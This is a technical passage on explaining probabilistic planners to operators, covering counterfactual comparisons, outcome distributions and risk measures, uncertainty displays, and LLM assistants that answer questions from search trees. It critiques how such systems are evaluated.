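| Planned | 0.036 | 0.731 | about 366 |
| Drawn by the user | 0.684 | 0.296 | about 150 |

In the run that prompted the question, however, the drawn path would have earned 334 and the planned policy 270. The user had already seen where the person was and drew a path straight there. The planner didn't have that information when it chose, so the comparison needs to cover every possible location. An operator who has just watched a rover get stuck may make the same mistake of judging the choice in hindsight and favor the ridge, which would have taken 6 hours instead of 22.

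With discounting, a policy scores higher for finding the person sooner as well as more often. The figures therefore don't quite mean that the planned policy finds the person about twice as often, which is what Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the user. The figures for the drawn path fit a five-by-five grid and a discount factor of 0.95. If those values are right, the path crosses 9 of the 25 cells and finds the person 36% of the time, not 30%.

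A more serious problem is that the drawn path never reacts to new information. The robot gets a noisy signal when it is within one cell of the person, and the planned policy can then turn it towards them. A robot following the fixed list of moves would carry on past the person. Few people who draw a route intend that, so the comparison probably underrates their idea. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that users adapt to new information and call this a substantial limitation. In the meantime, the explainer could ask users what they would do after a signal, or let the planned policy take over when one arrives.

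In the paper's second case, the user wants the robot to visit a valuable cell in the far corner, but the battery can't get it there and back. The program therefore evaluates a shortened path, which never reaches the corner and finds the person less often than the planned policy (0.241 against 0.550). The most useful part of the answer is that the battery rules out the user's route, since the figures describe a path the user didn't propose.

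### Letting the planner propose the alternative

A user who suspects that the plan is wrong may not have a better one in mind. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan have the program search for alternatives. Their planner minimises a weighted sum of several objectives. For each objective, the program looks for a policy that does better than the plan on that objective and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

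The ravine planner's hours can be split into driving time and rescues, with each rescue counting as 20 hours. The planned policy averages 2.25 hours of driving and 0.125 rescues. No policy has a shorter average driving time. The only policy with fewer rescues takes the ridge and stays on it, which means 6 hours of driving and no rescues. The one-step alternative averages 3.25 hours of driving and the same 0.125 rescues. The method would never offer this weak comparison, because it improves on the plan in neither respect.

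To find the alternatives, the program solves a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The main variables are x(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. For the objective to be improved, the program does the following:

- It minimises Σ x(s, a) × cost(s, a), where the cost keeps the original weights for the other objectives and gives this one only a small weight.
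- It requires the visits to satisfy the flow equations.
- It requires Σ x(s, a) × q(s, a) ≤ θ, where q is the amount of this objective used by each action and θ is the target.
- It allows only one action in each state, using variables that must be 0 or 1.

The last condition rules out policies that choose at random. Without it, a rover given a target of 0.0625 rescues would take the ravine on half its trips and the ridge on the other half. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude such policies because they are harder to describe and less suitable for a task the agent carries out once.

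The target also has to be far enough from the plan, because an alternative that is only a tiny improvement may be nearly identical to the plan and reveal little about the trade-off. The method therefore sets a larger improvement as a soft constraint, so the program can accept a smaller one with a penalty. The paper leaves the choice of target and penalty to later work, but suggests that the target could come from a user's question.

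The results go into a sentence template, which for the ravine would read:

"I could reduce the expected number of rescues by 0.125 by taking the ridge instead and staying on it. However, this would increase the expected driving time by 3.75 hours. I decided against this because the reduction in rescues is not worth the extra driving time."

The wording depends on the type of objective. The program reports collisions as an expected count, and travel time in minutes. For an objective with no natural unit, such as intrusiveness, it reports how many locations the robot would pass through at each level, for example "somewhat intrusive at 2 locations".

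This answers "why not the ridge?" much better than a comparison of Q-values does, and it states the trade-off in terms the operator can judge. But "not worth" reflects only the weights someone gave the planner. The template also can't include objectives missing from the planner, such as the operators' 12-hour deadline, so the explanation would omit the fact that the ridge always meets it. The method also doesn't address a user's proposed alternative if it isn't Pareto-optimal. A user who meant the one-step detour would need a direct comparison.

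Other methods search for the smallest change to a policy or run that reaches a chosen target. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes work by Kobialka and colleagues that modifies a policy as little as possible so that it reaches desirable states with high probability. *BXRL* (2026) describes a similar method, COUNTERPOL, which looks for the smallest shift in a policy's action probabilities that achieves a target reward. If the target for the ravine is no rescues, changing only the action at Start is not enough, because the policy still sends the rover down at the first ridge cell. The smallest sufficient change alters both actions, which gives the sustained alternative.

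*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) takes a completed run and finds the best alternative that differs from it in at most k actions. This could help an operator review a failed trip, but it depends on what would have happened to the rover after a different action, which the transition probabilities do not determine. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) therefore uses upper and lower bounds on those probabilities. It looks for the fewest changed actions that achieve the target on average, even in the worst case within the bounds. This can be stricter than necessary, since the bounds also allow combinations of probabilities that no single causal model could produce.

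For the trip in which the rover got stuck in its first hour in the ravine, staying on the ridge passes this test with any target of 6 hours or more, because nothing on the ridge depends on chance. Descending after an hour fails with a target of 6 hours, because the rover might have got stuck in the ravine then too.

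## Summarising the spread of outcomes and the risk

On average, the ravine route is 1.25 hours faster than staying on the ridge. That figure is a poor guide to any single trip, because the ravine usually saves 3 or 4 hours but sometimes adds 16 or more. An operator who is affected by the result of each trip needs the outcome distribution, which gives the probability of every possible total travel time.

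### Deriving the outcome distribution

Every ravine trip starts with 1 hour at Start, followed by some number of hours, k, driving in the ravine. For that to happen, the rover has to stay in the ravine k − 1 times, with probability 0.2 each time, and then either reach the goal or get stuck. A successful trip takes k + 1 hours and a trip with a rescue takes k + 21:

P(success after k hours in the ravine) = 0.2ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.7

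P(stuck after k hours in the ravine) = 0.2ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.1

| Total hours | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.868 |
| 5 or more, without a rescue | 0.007 | 0.875 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| 23 | 0.02 | 0.995 |
| 24 or more, with a rescue | 0.005 | 1 |

A histogram of these figures has two clusters with a wide gap between them. No trip takes the average time of 4.75 hours, and fewer than three trips in 10,000 take between 7 and 21 hours.

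If the model is small enough, a program can calculate the distribution of total hours exactly by tracking the hours used so far along with the rover's state. For a larger model, the explainer can estimate the distribution by sorting the totals from the stored rollouts.

### Which measure answers which question

A quantile is the smallest total that at least a given share of trips do not exceed. The 90th percentile, for example, is the quantile for a share of 90%. The tail average is the mean total over a stated share of the worst trips. In finance, these are called value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR).

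| Question | Measure | Ravine | Staying on the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do trips take on average? | Mean | 4.75 hours | 6 hours |
| How long does a middling trip take? | Median | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| How often is the rover late? | Probability of missing the 12-hour deadline | 12.5% | 0 |
| How much time is enough for three trips in four? | 75th percentile | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| How much time is enough for nine trips in ten? | 90th percentile | 22 hours | 6 hours |
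| How long do the bad trips take? | Average of the worst tenth | 22.3 hours | 6 hours |

The last ravine figure is the average length of the slowest tenth of trips. The 2.5% of trips that take 23 hours or more average 23.25 hours, and the other 7.5% all take 22 hours, so the average is (0.025 × 23.25 + 0.075 × 22) / 0.1 = 22.3 hours.

*Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) defines the tail average as the mean of all results at or beyond the chosen percentile. This works for a smooth distribution, but in the ravine many trips take exactly the same time. The cut-off for the worst quarter of trips is 3 hours, and 30% of trips take at least that long. The formula averages all of these trips and gives 11.2 hours, while the worst quarter alone averages 12.8 hours.

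Each measure can also be misleading even when it is correct. The probability of missing a deadline counts a trip a minute late the same as one ten hours late, and it depends heavily on the deadline. If the operators changed the deadline to 5 hours, trips along the ridge would miss it every time, while trips through the ravine would still miss it only about one time in eight.

Two nearby percentiles can be very different. The 85th percentile for the ravine is 4 hours and the 90th is 22, so an explainer could make the route look safe or dangerous by choosing between them. A percentile also doesn't depend on how bad the trips beyond it are. The 85th percentile would still be 4 hours if a rescue took 200 hours.

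The tail average reflects how bad those trips are, but it can fall between the clusters. Half of the trips in the worst quarter take about 3 hours and the other half take 22 or more, yet their average of 12.8 hours suggests trips that just miss the deadline. The standard deviation is worse, because a range of 4.75 ± 6.6 hours includes negative times and leaves out every rescue.

A sentence describes the ravine better than any single number can: "Seven in eight trips need no rescue and nearly always take 2 or 3 hours, while one in eight needs a rescue and takes at least 22 hours."

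### Sampling error in a simulated risk

The figures above are exact, but figures estimated from rollouts have sampling error. Suppose the rover gets stuck in 12 of 100 rollouts. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 6% to 20%, so the true risk could plausibly be anywhere in that range. The 95% means that if the explainer repeated the batch of 100 rollouts many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true probability.

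When no run fails, there is a simple rule for the upper bound. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3 / N

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure probability. (The Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.37% is higher because it allows only a 2.5% error at the upper end.) The rule is slightly cautious for small batches, giving a bound of 30% for ten clean runs where the exact formula gives 26%.

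The explainer can therefore say that if the risk were above 0.3%, a batch this clean would have been unlikely. Saying instead that there is a 95% chance the risk is below 0.3% would require an assumption about how likely different risks were to begin with. The bound also can't rule out a one-in-10,000 failure. It holds only if the explainer fixed the number of runs in advance and counted all of them, so throwing away a batch with a failure in it and trying again would make the bound meaningless.

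Estimating a percentile can take more rollouts than people expect. The 90th percentile for the ravine is 22 hours because slightly more than 10% of trips need a rescue. In a batch of 100 rollouts, there is a 28% chance that ten or fewer trips need one, and the batch's 90th percentile would then be an ordinary trip of around 4 hours. With 1,000 rollouts, the chance of this error falls to about 1%.

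The problem gets worse further into the tail because fewer runs reach it. A batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing none from the worst 1% of outcomes. With 1,000 runs, an average of the worst 1% would rest on only about ten of them, and basing it on 100 would take about 10,000 runs. An explainer who can't run that many should report a less extreme percentile and give the number of runs behind it.

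### Chance within the model and doubt about the model

More rollouts don't make the ravine safer or the planner's probabilities more accurate. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) uses the standard terms for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, such as whether a wheel slips. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The paper adds ontological uncertainty, which concerns how accurately the model represents reality.

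Suppose the planner's 10% hourly chance of getting stuck came from 50 logged hours in the ravine, during which a rover got stuck five times. The 95% interval for that chance is about 3% to 22%. If the chance of staying in the ravine is still 20%, the chance of getting stuck during a trip could be from 4% to 27%, and the average trip could take from 3.1 to 7.7 hours. The ridge's 6 hours falls inside that range, so the data do not establish that the ravine is faster.

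The explainer should run the simulation at the low, middle and high values and show the three results separately. If they were combined into one histogram, the reader couldn't tell how far collecting more driving data could narrow the spread.

Some doubts are not expressed as numbers, such as a worry that the logged hours all came from dry weather. Fygenson and colleagues tested ways to show such doubts in three preregistered studies with 923 people in total. Participants played the operator of an electrical circuit and saw a wind forecast with a 50% interval. They earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents to switch the circuit off, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind exceeded 50 miles an hour. In the first study, the chart had either no text or a line giving the forecasters' confidence as low or high.

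The text changed people's decisions. The later studies tested visual versions, including icons below the chart and changes to the interval's colour, transparency or blur, and several had similar effects. People therefore respond to a confidence label, but the studies don't show that responding helps them, because the outcomes that determined the bonuses followed the probabilities in the chart and the label added no information about those outcomes. For the rover, a plain line of text seems sufficient: "Confidence in these figures is low because they come from 50 hours of driving."

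### Learning the distribution without rollouts

An ordinary Q-learning agent keeps only an average for each action. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the whole outcome distribution, which Théate and Ernst write as Z(s, a). It satisfies a version of Bellman's equation:

Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Z(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state, and the equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution.

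The ravine example shows how this works without any rollouts. From the ravine, the remaining time is 1 hour plus one of three amounts: nothing (probability 0.7), 20 hours (0.1), or the remaining time from the ravine again (0.2). Suppose the program starts with a remaining time of zero for a rover still in the ravine. The first update gives 1 hour with probability 0.9 and 21 hours with probability 0.1. Putting that result back into the equation gives 1 hour (0.7), 2 hours (0.18), 21 hours (0.1) and 22 hours (0.02). Further updates converge on the exact distribution.

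A learning agent updates its estimates from experience. After each step, it adds the reward to its current distribution for the next state, then moves its distribution for the previous state towards the result. In practice, a neural network represents each distribution, and training reduces a measure of the distance between the old estimate and the new one.

Théate and Ernst use the learned distributions to choose actions as well as to explain them. Their agent picks the action with the highest utility:

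U(s, a) = α × mean of Z(s, a) + (1 − α) × risk of Z(s, a)

The risk term can be a percentile or a tail average, and α sets the balance between it and the average reward. The tests used three grids of nine squares, each with a safer route and a risky one that was better on average. α was 0.5, and the risk term was the 10th percentile of the total reward. On the grid that combined a trap with random wind, an ordinary deep Q-learning agent averaged 0.347, with a 10th percentile of −1.03. The risk-sensitive agent averaged slightly less, 0.333, but its 10th percentile was much higher, at 0.018. On another grid, the average fell further, from 0.3 to 0.1.

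With the same settings, a rover would score the ravine at 0.5 × 4.75 + 0.5 × 22 = 13.4 hours and the ridge at 6, so it would take the ridge. But a small change in the percentile can reverse this choice. If the risk term used the cutoff for the worst 15% of trips instead of the worst 10%, its value for the ravine would drop from 22 hours to 4. The ravine would then score 4.4, and the rover would go back to taking it. A tail average would avoid this, since the worst 15% of ravine trips still average 19.3 hours.

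To provide an explanation, Théate and Ernst plotted the learned distributions for one important state in each grid, with the mean, risk and utility marked. The plots showed the separate peaks that made the routes risky. For the ravine, such a plot would show the 22-hour cluster that a Q-value leaves out, but not where the delay happens, so it works best next to a visit map. As with Q-values, the distribution for "take the ridge" would include the descent into the ravine if the agent minimises the average.

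The evidence for this method is limited. Théate and Ernst judged the accuracy of the distributions by eye, offer no guarantee that the method converges, and describe the results as a proof of concept. They claim the plots make decisions easier to interpret but did not test this with users.

### How people read displays of uncertainty

An interval is the most compact display, but it works badly for the ravine. The central 50% interval, 2 to 3 hours, leaves out the rescues, and the central 90% interval, 2 to 22 hours, makes a 12-hour trip look normal. The choice of interval can also change what people do. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the power-cut task in which people made more cautious decisions when they saw a 95% interval than when they saw a 50% one, probably because people check whether the interval crosses the danger line. An operator who did that would accept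 the ravine after seeing the 50% interval and reject it after seeing the 90% one.

Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed the quantile dotplot in *When (ish) is My Bus?* so that people could count chances instead of judging areas. Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, and the program places the dots at evenly spaced quantiles. With 40 dots, the ravine plot has 28 dots at 2 hours, six at 3, one at 4, four at 22 and one at 23. A reader can count the five late dots at a glance, and they represent a 12.5% risk. Twenty dots would not work as well, because the same risk would come to two and a half dots.

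They tested the idea on 541 people, 90% of whom already used a bus-arrival app. Each participant saw four displays of a bus's predicted arrival time and estimated probabilities from them, such as the chance that the bus would come within 10 minutes. For a true probability of 50%, the estimates had the following spread:

| Display | Standard deviation of estimates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 20 dots | 11 |
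| 100 dots | 13 |
| Density plot (a smooth curve) | 13 |
| 50 stripes | 16 |

People probably stop counting when there are too many dots and judge the area instead. Participants were also more confident with 20 dots, at 81 out of 100 compared with 73 for the next-best display. This was the only display where more confident answers tended to be more accurate. But they found it less attractive than the density plot, rating it 43 out of 100 compared with 66.

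Better estimates don't guarantee better decisions, so *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested decisions directly and paid people according to their choices. Each of the 408 participants used one of ten displays to decide when to leave for a bus, up to 40 times, and saw the result after each decision. By the end, people with a 50-dot plot made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time, and their decisions were more consistent.

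A cumulative plot, which shows the chance of still catching the bus at each departure time, worked nearly as well. How well text worked depended on the probability it gave. People who read an 85% figure hardly improved with practice, while those who read a 60% or 99% figure did.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) notes that every arrival distribution in this experiment had a different mean. A perfectly rational participant who knew the set of distributions could therefore have worked out the best choice from the mean alone, so the dots helped by making the information easier to use. The participants also had dozens of chances to learn, whereas an operator may see the ravine plot once.

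Readers new to quantile dotplots may need an explanation. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants unfamiliar with the dotplots found them fuzzier than density plots. In a second pilot, which included an explanation, participants found them more concrete. A caption such as "each dot is one trip in 40" would be an easy precaution.

Animation avoids unfamiliar symbols. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) showed people one random outcome after another, for 400 milliseconds each. They divided 288 people equally between this animation, error bars and violin plots (mirrored histograms). For questions about a single quantity, the three displays gave similar results overall, but the animation was worse for finding the average of a widely spread quantity.

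Participants answered questions about two quantities far more accurately with the animation. When they estimated how often one quantity was larger than the other, their average error was 9 to 13 percentage points with the animation and 35 to 63 with the static displays. The gap was widest when the two quantities rose and fell together, because separate static plots don't show that relationship.

When two policies are compared using paired random numbers, the one-step alternative takes exactly an hour longer than the plan on every trip, but two separate histograms would overlap so much that a reader could miss the constant difference. Animated pairs would make the difference obvious. If it is known which comparison the user wants, it is simpler to print the answer, such as "The ravine is faster than staying on the ridge on 87% of trips."

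Animation is a poor way to show rare failures. The typical viewer in that experiment watched 89 frames, and someone who watches 89 random trips has a 91% chance of missing a failure that occurs on one trip in 1,000.

For a single risk, words and simple pictures may be enough. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), a medical review, concludes that people understand "X out of 100" more easily than a percentage, and recommends icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the affected ones highlighted. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* (2025), an online randomised survey, an icon array of 100 people was the most popular format and the one participants most often read correctly.

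Not every study finds an advantage for graphics over text. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (2024) compared three ways of presenting survival rates after breast cancer treatment. With text, 84% of participants answered every question about the main message correctly, compared with 84% with a bar graph and 82% with an icon array. For questions about exact figures, the shares were 42%, 36% and 30%, respectively.

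None of this directly tests the "one in eight" wording. That wording is short and easy to picture, but it is awkward for comparisons, because "one in 12" is a smaller risk than "one in eight" even though 12 is the larger number. When comparing two policies, the explainer should use the same denominator for both, such as "125 trips in 1,000 need a rescue on the ravine route, and none in 1,000 on the ridge".

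## Answering users' questions with a language model and the planner

A map or dotplot answers a question that the explainer chose in advance. With a large language model (LLM), users can type questions of their own, and a program can look for the answers in the planner's simulations. Most of these systems work in roughly the same way:

1. Parse the question to find out what kind it is, such as "why?", "why not?" or "what if?"
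2. Find the state and action it refers to in the planner's records.
3. Check whether the planner simulated that action often enough to support an answer.
4. If it did not, run more simulations from that point.
5. Report the numbers in ordinary language.

Suppose an operator asks an MCTS planner "why not the ridge?" In the earlier example, about 85 of the 1,000 search simulations tried the ridge. If all of them then descended into the ravine, their average length would have a margin of error of about 1.4 hours, which is larger than the 1-hour gap between the two actions. The program should therefore run more simulations before it answers.

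But extra simulations don't help if the program has misread the question. A new search from the first ridge cell will settle on descending, so it will show what happens if the rover takes one step onto the ridge, even if the operator meant staying there. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for learned policies. It uses five LLM agents to match questions to explanation tools, and can turn a described behaviour into a new rule-based policy. For the rover, that rule would be "stay on the ridge until the goal".

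### Translating questions into logic

One way to keep an LLM's answers accurate is to translate the user's question into formal logic before consulting the search tree. An, Baier and colleagues did this before they added an LLM, in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024). Their planner assigns passengers to shared vehicles in a paratransit service, which carries people who book trips individually. A dispatcher fills in the blanks in a template question, and the program converts it into computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for statements about branching futures.

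In CTL, A means "on every branch" and E means "on at least one branch". G means "at all times" and F means "at some time". The requirement that a passenger always arrives on time becomes:

AG( estimated arrival ≤ requested arrival + allowed delay )

The program checks this formula at each node of the search tree, records any violations and puts the figures into an answer template. In one example, the planner simulated about 150 futures, and the passenger arrived 19 to 27 minutes late in about 10% of them.

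These figures matter because a formula can only be true or false. An and colleagues translate the question "will the passenger be dropped off too late?" into two formulas, "always late" and "always on time", and both are false if the passenger is late in 10% of futures.

Checking "every branch" of a search tree is also a problem, because some branches come from chance and others from actions that the planner tried and rejected. In the ravine example, a rover that stays on the ridge can never get stuck. Yet AG(not stuck) is false at the first ridge cell if the search ever tried descending from there and a simulated rover got stuck. To test the full ridge route, the program has to remove the branches where the rover descends.

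Percentages calculated from the tree can also be misleading. For each hour the rover might spend in the ravine, the tree has one branch that reaches the goal and one that leads to a rescue. A program that counted each finished branch once would report that half of them involve a rescue, when the true probability of a rescue is one in eight. Weighting the branches by how often the search visited them only partly fixes this, because those counts also reflect exploration.

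To answer "why not that vehicle?", the program first checks whether the alternative breaks a hard constraint, such as the number of seats. If it does, that is the answer. If not, the program compares punctuality and the planner's scores. To answer "what if?", it finds the node for the alternative and runs MCTS from there. In one sample answer, the planner examined 74 new scenarios, and the passenger arrived about 33 minutes early in 84% of them. The answer doesn't include a 95% interval, which would be about 73% to 91% even if the scenarios were independent runs.

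An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate these explanations, a map and a picture of the search tree in five scenarios. The text explanations got the highest average ratings for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in assessing reliability. The participants came from a mailing list and an institute's Slack channels, and 73% were unfamiliar with paratransit. The study did not test whether participants could predict or correct the planner's decisions.

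### Adding a language model

Templates limit what people can ask. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users write questions in their own words. An LLM sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types, then writes the logic for it, following examples of that type. Ordinary code evaluates the logic on the search tree, and an LLM turns the result into an answer.

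The code draws on three levels of evidence. Some questions need only a value from one node, such as a vehicle's occupancy. Others need an average over many nodes, and the most complex require comparing two branches using CTL. For general questions about how the planner works, the system instead searches a 3,000-word knowledge base.

They tested the system on 620 questions, three times each. With a GPT-4 model, the share of answers that passed FactCC, an automatic check of factual consistency, rose from 42% for the plain model to 72% for the full system. With three attempts allowed per question, the share rose from 51% to 81%. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference answer, rose from 40% to 88% on single attempts.

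These are large improvements, but 28% of first answers still fail the check. Neither measure is designed to check whether a percentage in the answer matches the search tree. An answer with 12% instead of 21% could still be very similar to the reference.

*LogiEx* (2026) presents a fuller version of this approach, in which a user's "what if?" question can start a new search under the conditions the user states. It reports up to 7.9 times the BERTScore of plain LLMs and up to 1.6 times their FactCC score, and practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives. The BERTScore ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the 2025 paper has the same ratio for a Llama model, where the baseline is only 12%.

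Using logic is easier to justify when a question has a definite answer, such as whether a course schedule satisfies its constraints. *TRACE-CS* (2024) combines logic with an LLM to explain course schedules, and reports perfect logical correctness, compared with 54.1% accuracy for GPT-4.1 alone. But for a planner that deals with chance, correct logic applied to too few simulations can still produce a bad estimate.

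### Letting the model read the search tree

Lu and colleagues point out that experts also have to redesign the logic's question types, variables and scoring functions for each new problem. Their system drops the logic and gives the LLM the relevant statistics from the saved search tree, including visit counts, average values and risks. It follows the five steps at the start of this section, using Llama 3.3 to parse the questions and write the answers.

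They tested it on 21 questions about an agent crossing the simulated frozen lake.

| Part of the process | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 |
| State the question refers to | 20 of 21 |
| Action the question refers to | 15 of 21 |
| Path the question refers to | 19 of 21 |
| Whether the tree has enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
| Final answer passes every keyword check | 15 of 21 |

Identifying the action is the weakest step. A mistake there is serious because the program may run extra simulations of the wrong action and explain the results fluently. We can learn little about LLMs from the perfect score for judging the evidence, because that step used fixed rules with a person involved.

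The keyword checks tested whether answers mentioned the agent's action, the action in the question and some evidence about risk. Some of the counts differ between the paper's text and its table. The agent's action appears in 15 answers in the text and 16 in the table. The action in the question appears in 16 of 18 answers in the text and 19 of 19 in the table. Both give the figure of 15 out of 21, but with so few questions its 95% interval is 48% to 89%. The checks did not test whether what the answers said was true.

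The sample answer in the paper shows why this matters. The user asks why the agent chose Left at state 6. The answer correctly says that Left had the highest average value, but it also says that the agent rejected Down because of its 34.1% risk. A few lines later, it gives the risks as follows:

| Action | Risk in the list |
|---|---|
| Left | 58.4% |
| Down | 78.4% |
| Right | 60.0% |
| Up | not mentioned |

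If Down's risk were 34.1%, it would be the safest of the three, and avoiding risk would be a reason to choose it, so the argument only works with the other figure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the answer omits an available action, so the user can't tell whether Up was impossible, barely explored or left out by mistake. They don't mention the conflicting risk figures.

The rules of the game suggest a deeper problem. On the standard four-by-four map, state 6 has a hole on each side. The agent moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to either side with equal probability. If it chooses Left or Right, it is equally likely to fall into the hole on that side, move up or move down, so the two actions are equally good. Down leads straight into a hole two-thirds of the time, so its risk cannot be 34.1%.

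If the test used this map, a good answer would be that Left and Right are equally good here and the search happened to give Left a slightly higher score. The search tried Left 363 times, so its 58.4% risk estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points even if the simulations were independent, which is three times the gap between Left and Right. The LLM presented a difference that was probably noise as the agent's reason.

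Better prompts might help, as Lu and colleagues suggest, but ordinary code could prevent much of this. The code could print a table of every available action with its value, risk and number of simulations, leaving the LLM to write only the surrounding text. It could then check each number in that text against the table, which would catch the 34.1%. It could also label two actions "no clear difference" when their values are too close to separate.

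### Giving the model tools

An LLM can also operate the planner. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists planning a rover's work near the Moon's south pole. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Each drilling operation takes 5.5 hours. Driving speed is uncertain and depends on the direction of the Sun, which sits low on the horizon and interferes with the cameras.

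An MCTS planner chooses the order of the sites, and a separate pathfinding program fills in the route between them. The assistant can call these tools:

- plan a complete mission
- change the start time
- add or replace a point of interest
- replan with a different ice map
- plan within a region that the user draws
- use drill sites that the user chooses
- force a particular order of sites
- simulate the current plan many times to assess its risk

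The assistant can also search mission documents, the planner's code and saved results. Its prompt requires every factual claim to come from a tool result or the user's question. The assistant can rerun the planner but cannot change how the planner makes decisions.

This design handles many "why not?" questions well because the user's suggestion becomes an input to the planner. For example, when Ho and colleagues forced a different order of drill sites, the trip took 24.45 hours instead of 20.15, so a scientist who asked for that order would learn that it misses the deadline.

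They tested four versions of the assistant on 115 questions, with GPT-5.4 as the LLM. Faithfulness here means the share of factual claims supported by the tool outputs and other source data. Correct behaviour means answering, asking for clarification or refusing when each is appropriate. Task success means calling every expected tool with the expected settings.

| Version | Faithfulness | Correct behaviour | Task success |
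|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 26.7% | 78.0% | – |
| With the prompt's rules | 56.1% | 33.7% | – |
| With rules and planner tools | 72.6% | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| With rules, planner tools and retrieval | 90.9% | 79.1% | 46.8% |

The second row shows the risk of relying on faithfulness alone. Adding rules more than doubled faithfulness without giving the model any new information, but correct behaviour fell by more than half. The model probably declined to answer more often, and an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

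The 90.9% figure can also make complete answers seem more reliable than they are. The abstract describes it as the share of faithful responses, but the method section defines it as a share of claims. If each claim independently had a 90.9% chance of being right, only about 62% of answers with five claims would be entirely right.

Task success was much lower, at 46.8%. Ho and colleagues note that the assistant can sometimes reach the right answer with different tools. This is true of lookups, but if the assistant gets a setting wrong in a new plan, its answer will accurately describe a plan the user didn't ask about. Checking the answer claim by claim would not catch this error.

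Asking the same question again probably wouldn't help much. The assistant got the tools right on all four attempts for 41.9% of questions, which is close to its average success rate, so it succeeded only about 8% of the time on the rest. It would be safer for the assistant to state its interpretation before the result, such as "I simulated staying on the ridge for the whole trip."

### Which scores can be trusted?

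Another LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the claims in these answers were faithful, so the 90.9% is only as reliable as that judge. Ho and colleagues labelled about 50 responses by hand, a minority of the total, and compared their labels with the judge's.

Simple agreement can be misleading here. If people consider 90% of answers faithful, a judge that approves everything will agree with them 90% of the time without detecting a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

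κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Opus 4.8 agreed with the human labels 87.8% of the time. Its kappa of 0.621 implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. When GPT-5.4 acted as the judge, it agreed only 50% of the time, and its kappa was −0.095, slightly worse than chance.

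Ho and colleagues reject any judge with a kappa below 0.6. That rule keeps the faithfulness scores in the table but excludes those from the GPT-5.4 judge, including the 65.3% for a version of the assistant that used Opus 4.8 as its LLM. That score therefore can't show that Opus 4.8 is a less faithful assistant than GPT-5.4, although they partly rely on it when recommending GPT-5.4. Better reasons for the choice are that GPT-5.4 took about 11 seconds per question, compared with 30 for Opus 4.8, and that Opus 4.8 sometimes invented details. For example, when asked about spare time, it attributed 1.4 hours of slack to one segment of the route, a number that no tool had returned.

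Even the accepted judge only just passed the agreement threshold. With about 50 labels, the 95% interval for its kappa is roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so its true agreement could be well below that threshold. It also disagreed with people on about one response in eight, which is more than the 9.1% of claims it marked as unfaithful. The exact faithfulness figure of 90.9% therefore deserves little weight. Judging errors are much less likely to explain the improvement from 26.7%, unless the judge was heavily biased towards one version. They don't affect task success, because a program can compare the tool calls with a list.

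### What a risk answer should include

To assess risk, the assistant simulates the current plan repeatedly with random driving speeds. It can also use best-case, worst-case or user-specified speeds, which helps when someone doubts the planner's model. It reports the share of successful runs and several percentiles of the total time.

In the example, 99.5% of 200 rollouts finished within 24 hours, so one run was late. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the probability of lateness, p, at which one or fewer late runs would occur only 2.5% of the time:

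(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹⁹ = 0.025

Solving this gives p ≈ 0.028. The result is therefore compatible with a true late-trip rate of up to about 2.8%, or one in 36, whereas "99.5% on time" corresponds to one in 200. The 99th percentile is even less certain because it depends on the two slowest runs.

If one of 200 rollouts was late, the assistant could say, "One of 200 simulated trips was late. If the model is right, the true risk could be as high as about 3%." Running 2,000 rollouts would give a much more useful answer. If ten of them were late, the interval for the true risk would be about 0.24% to 0.92%.

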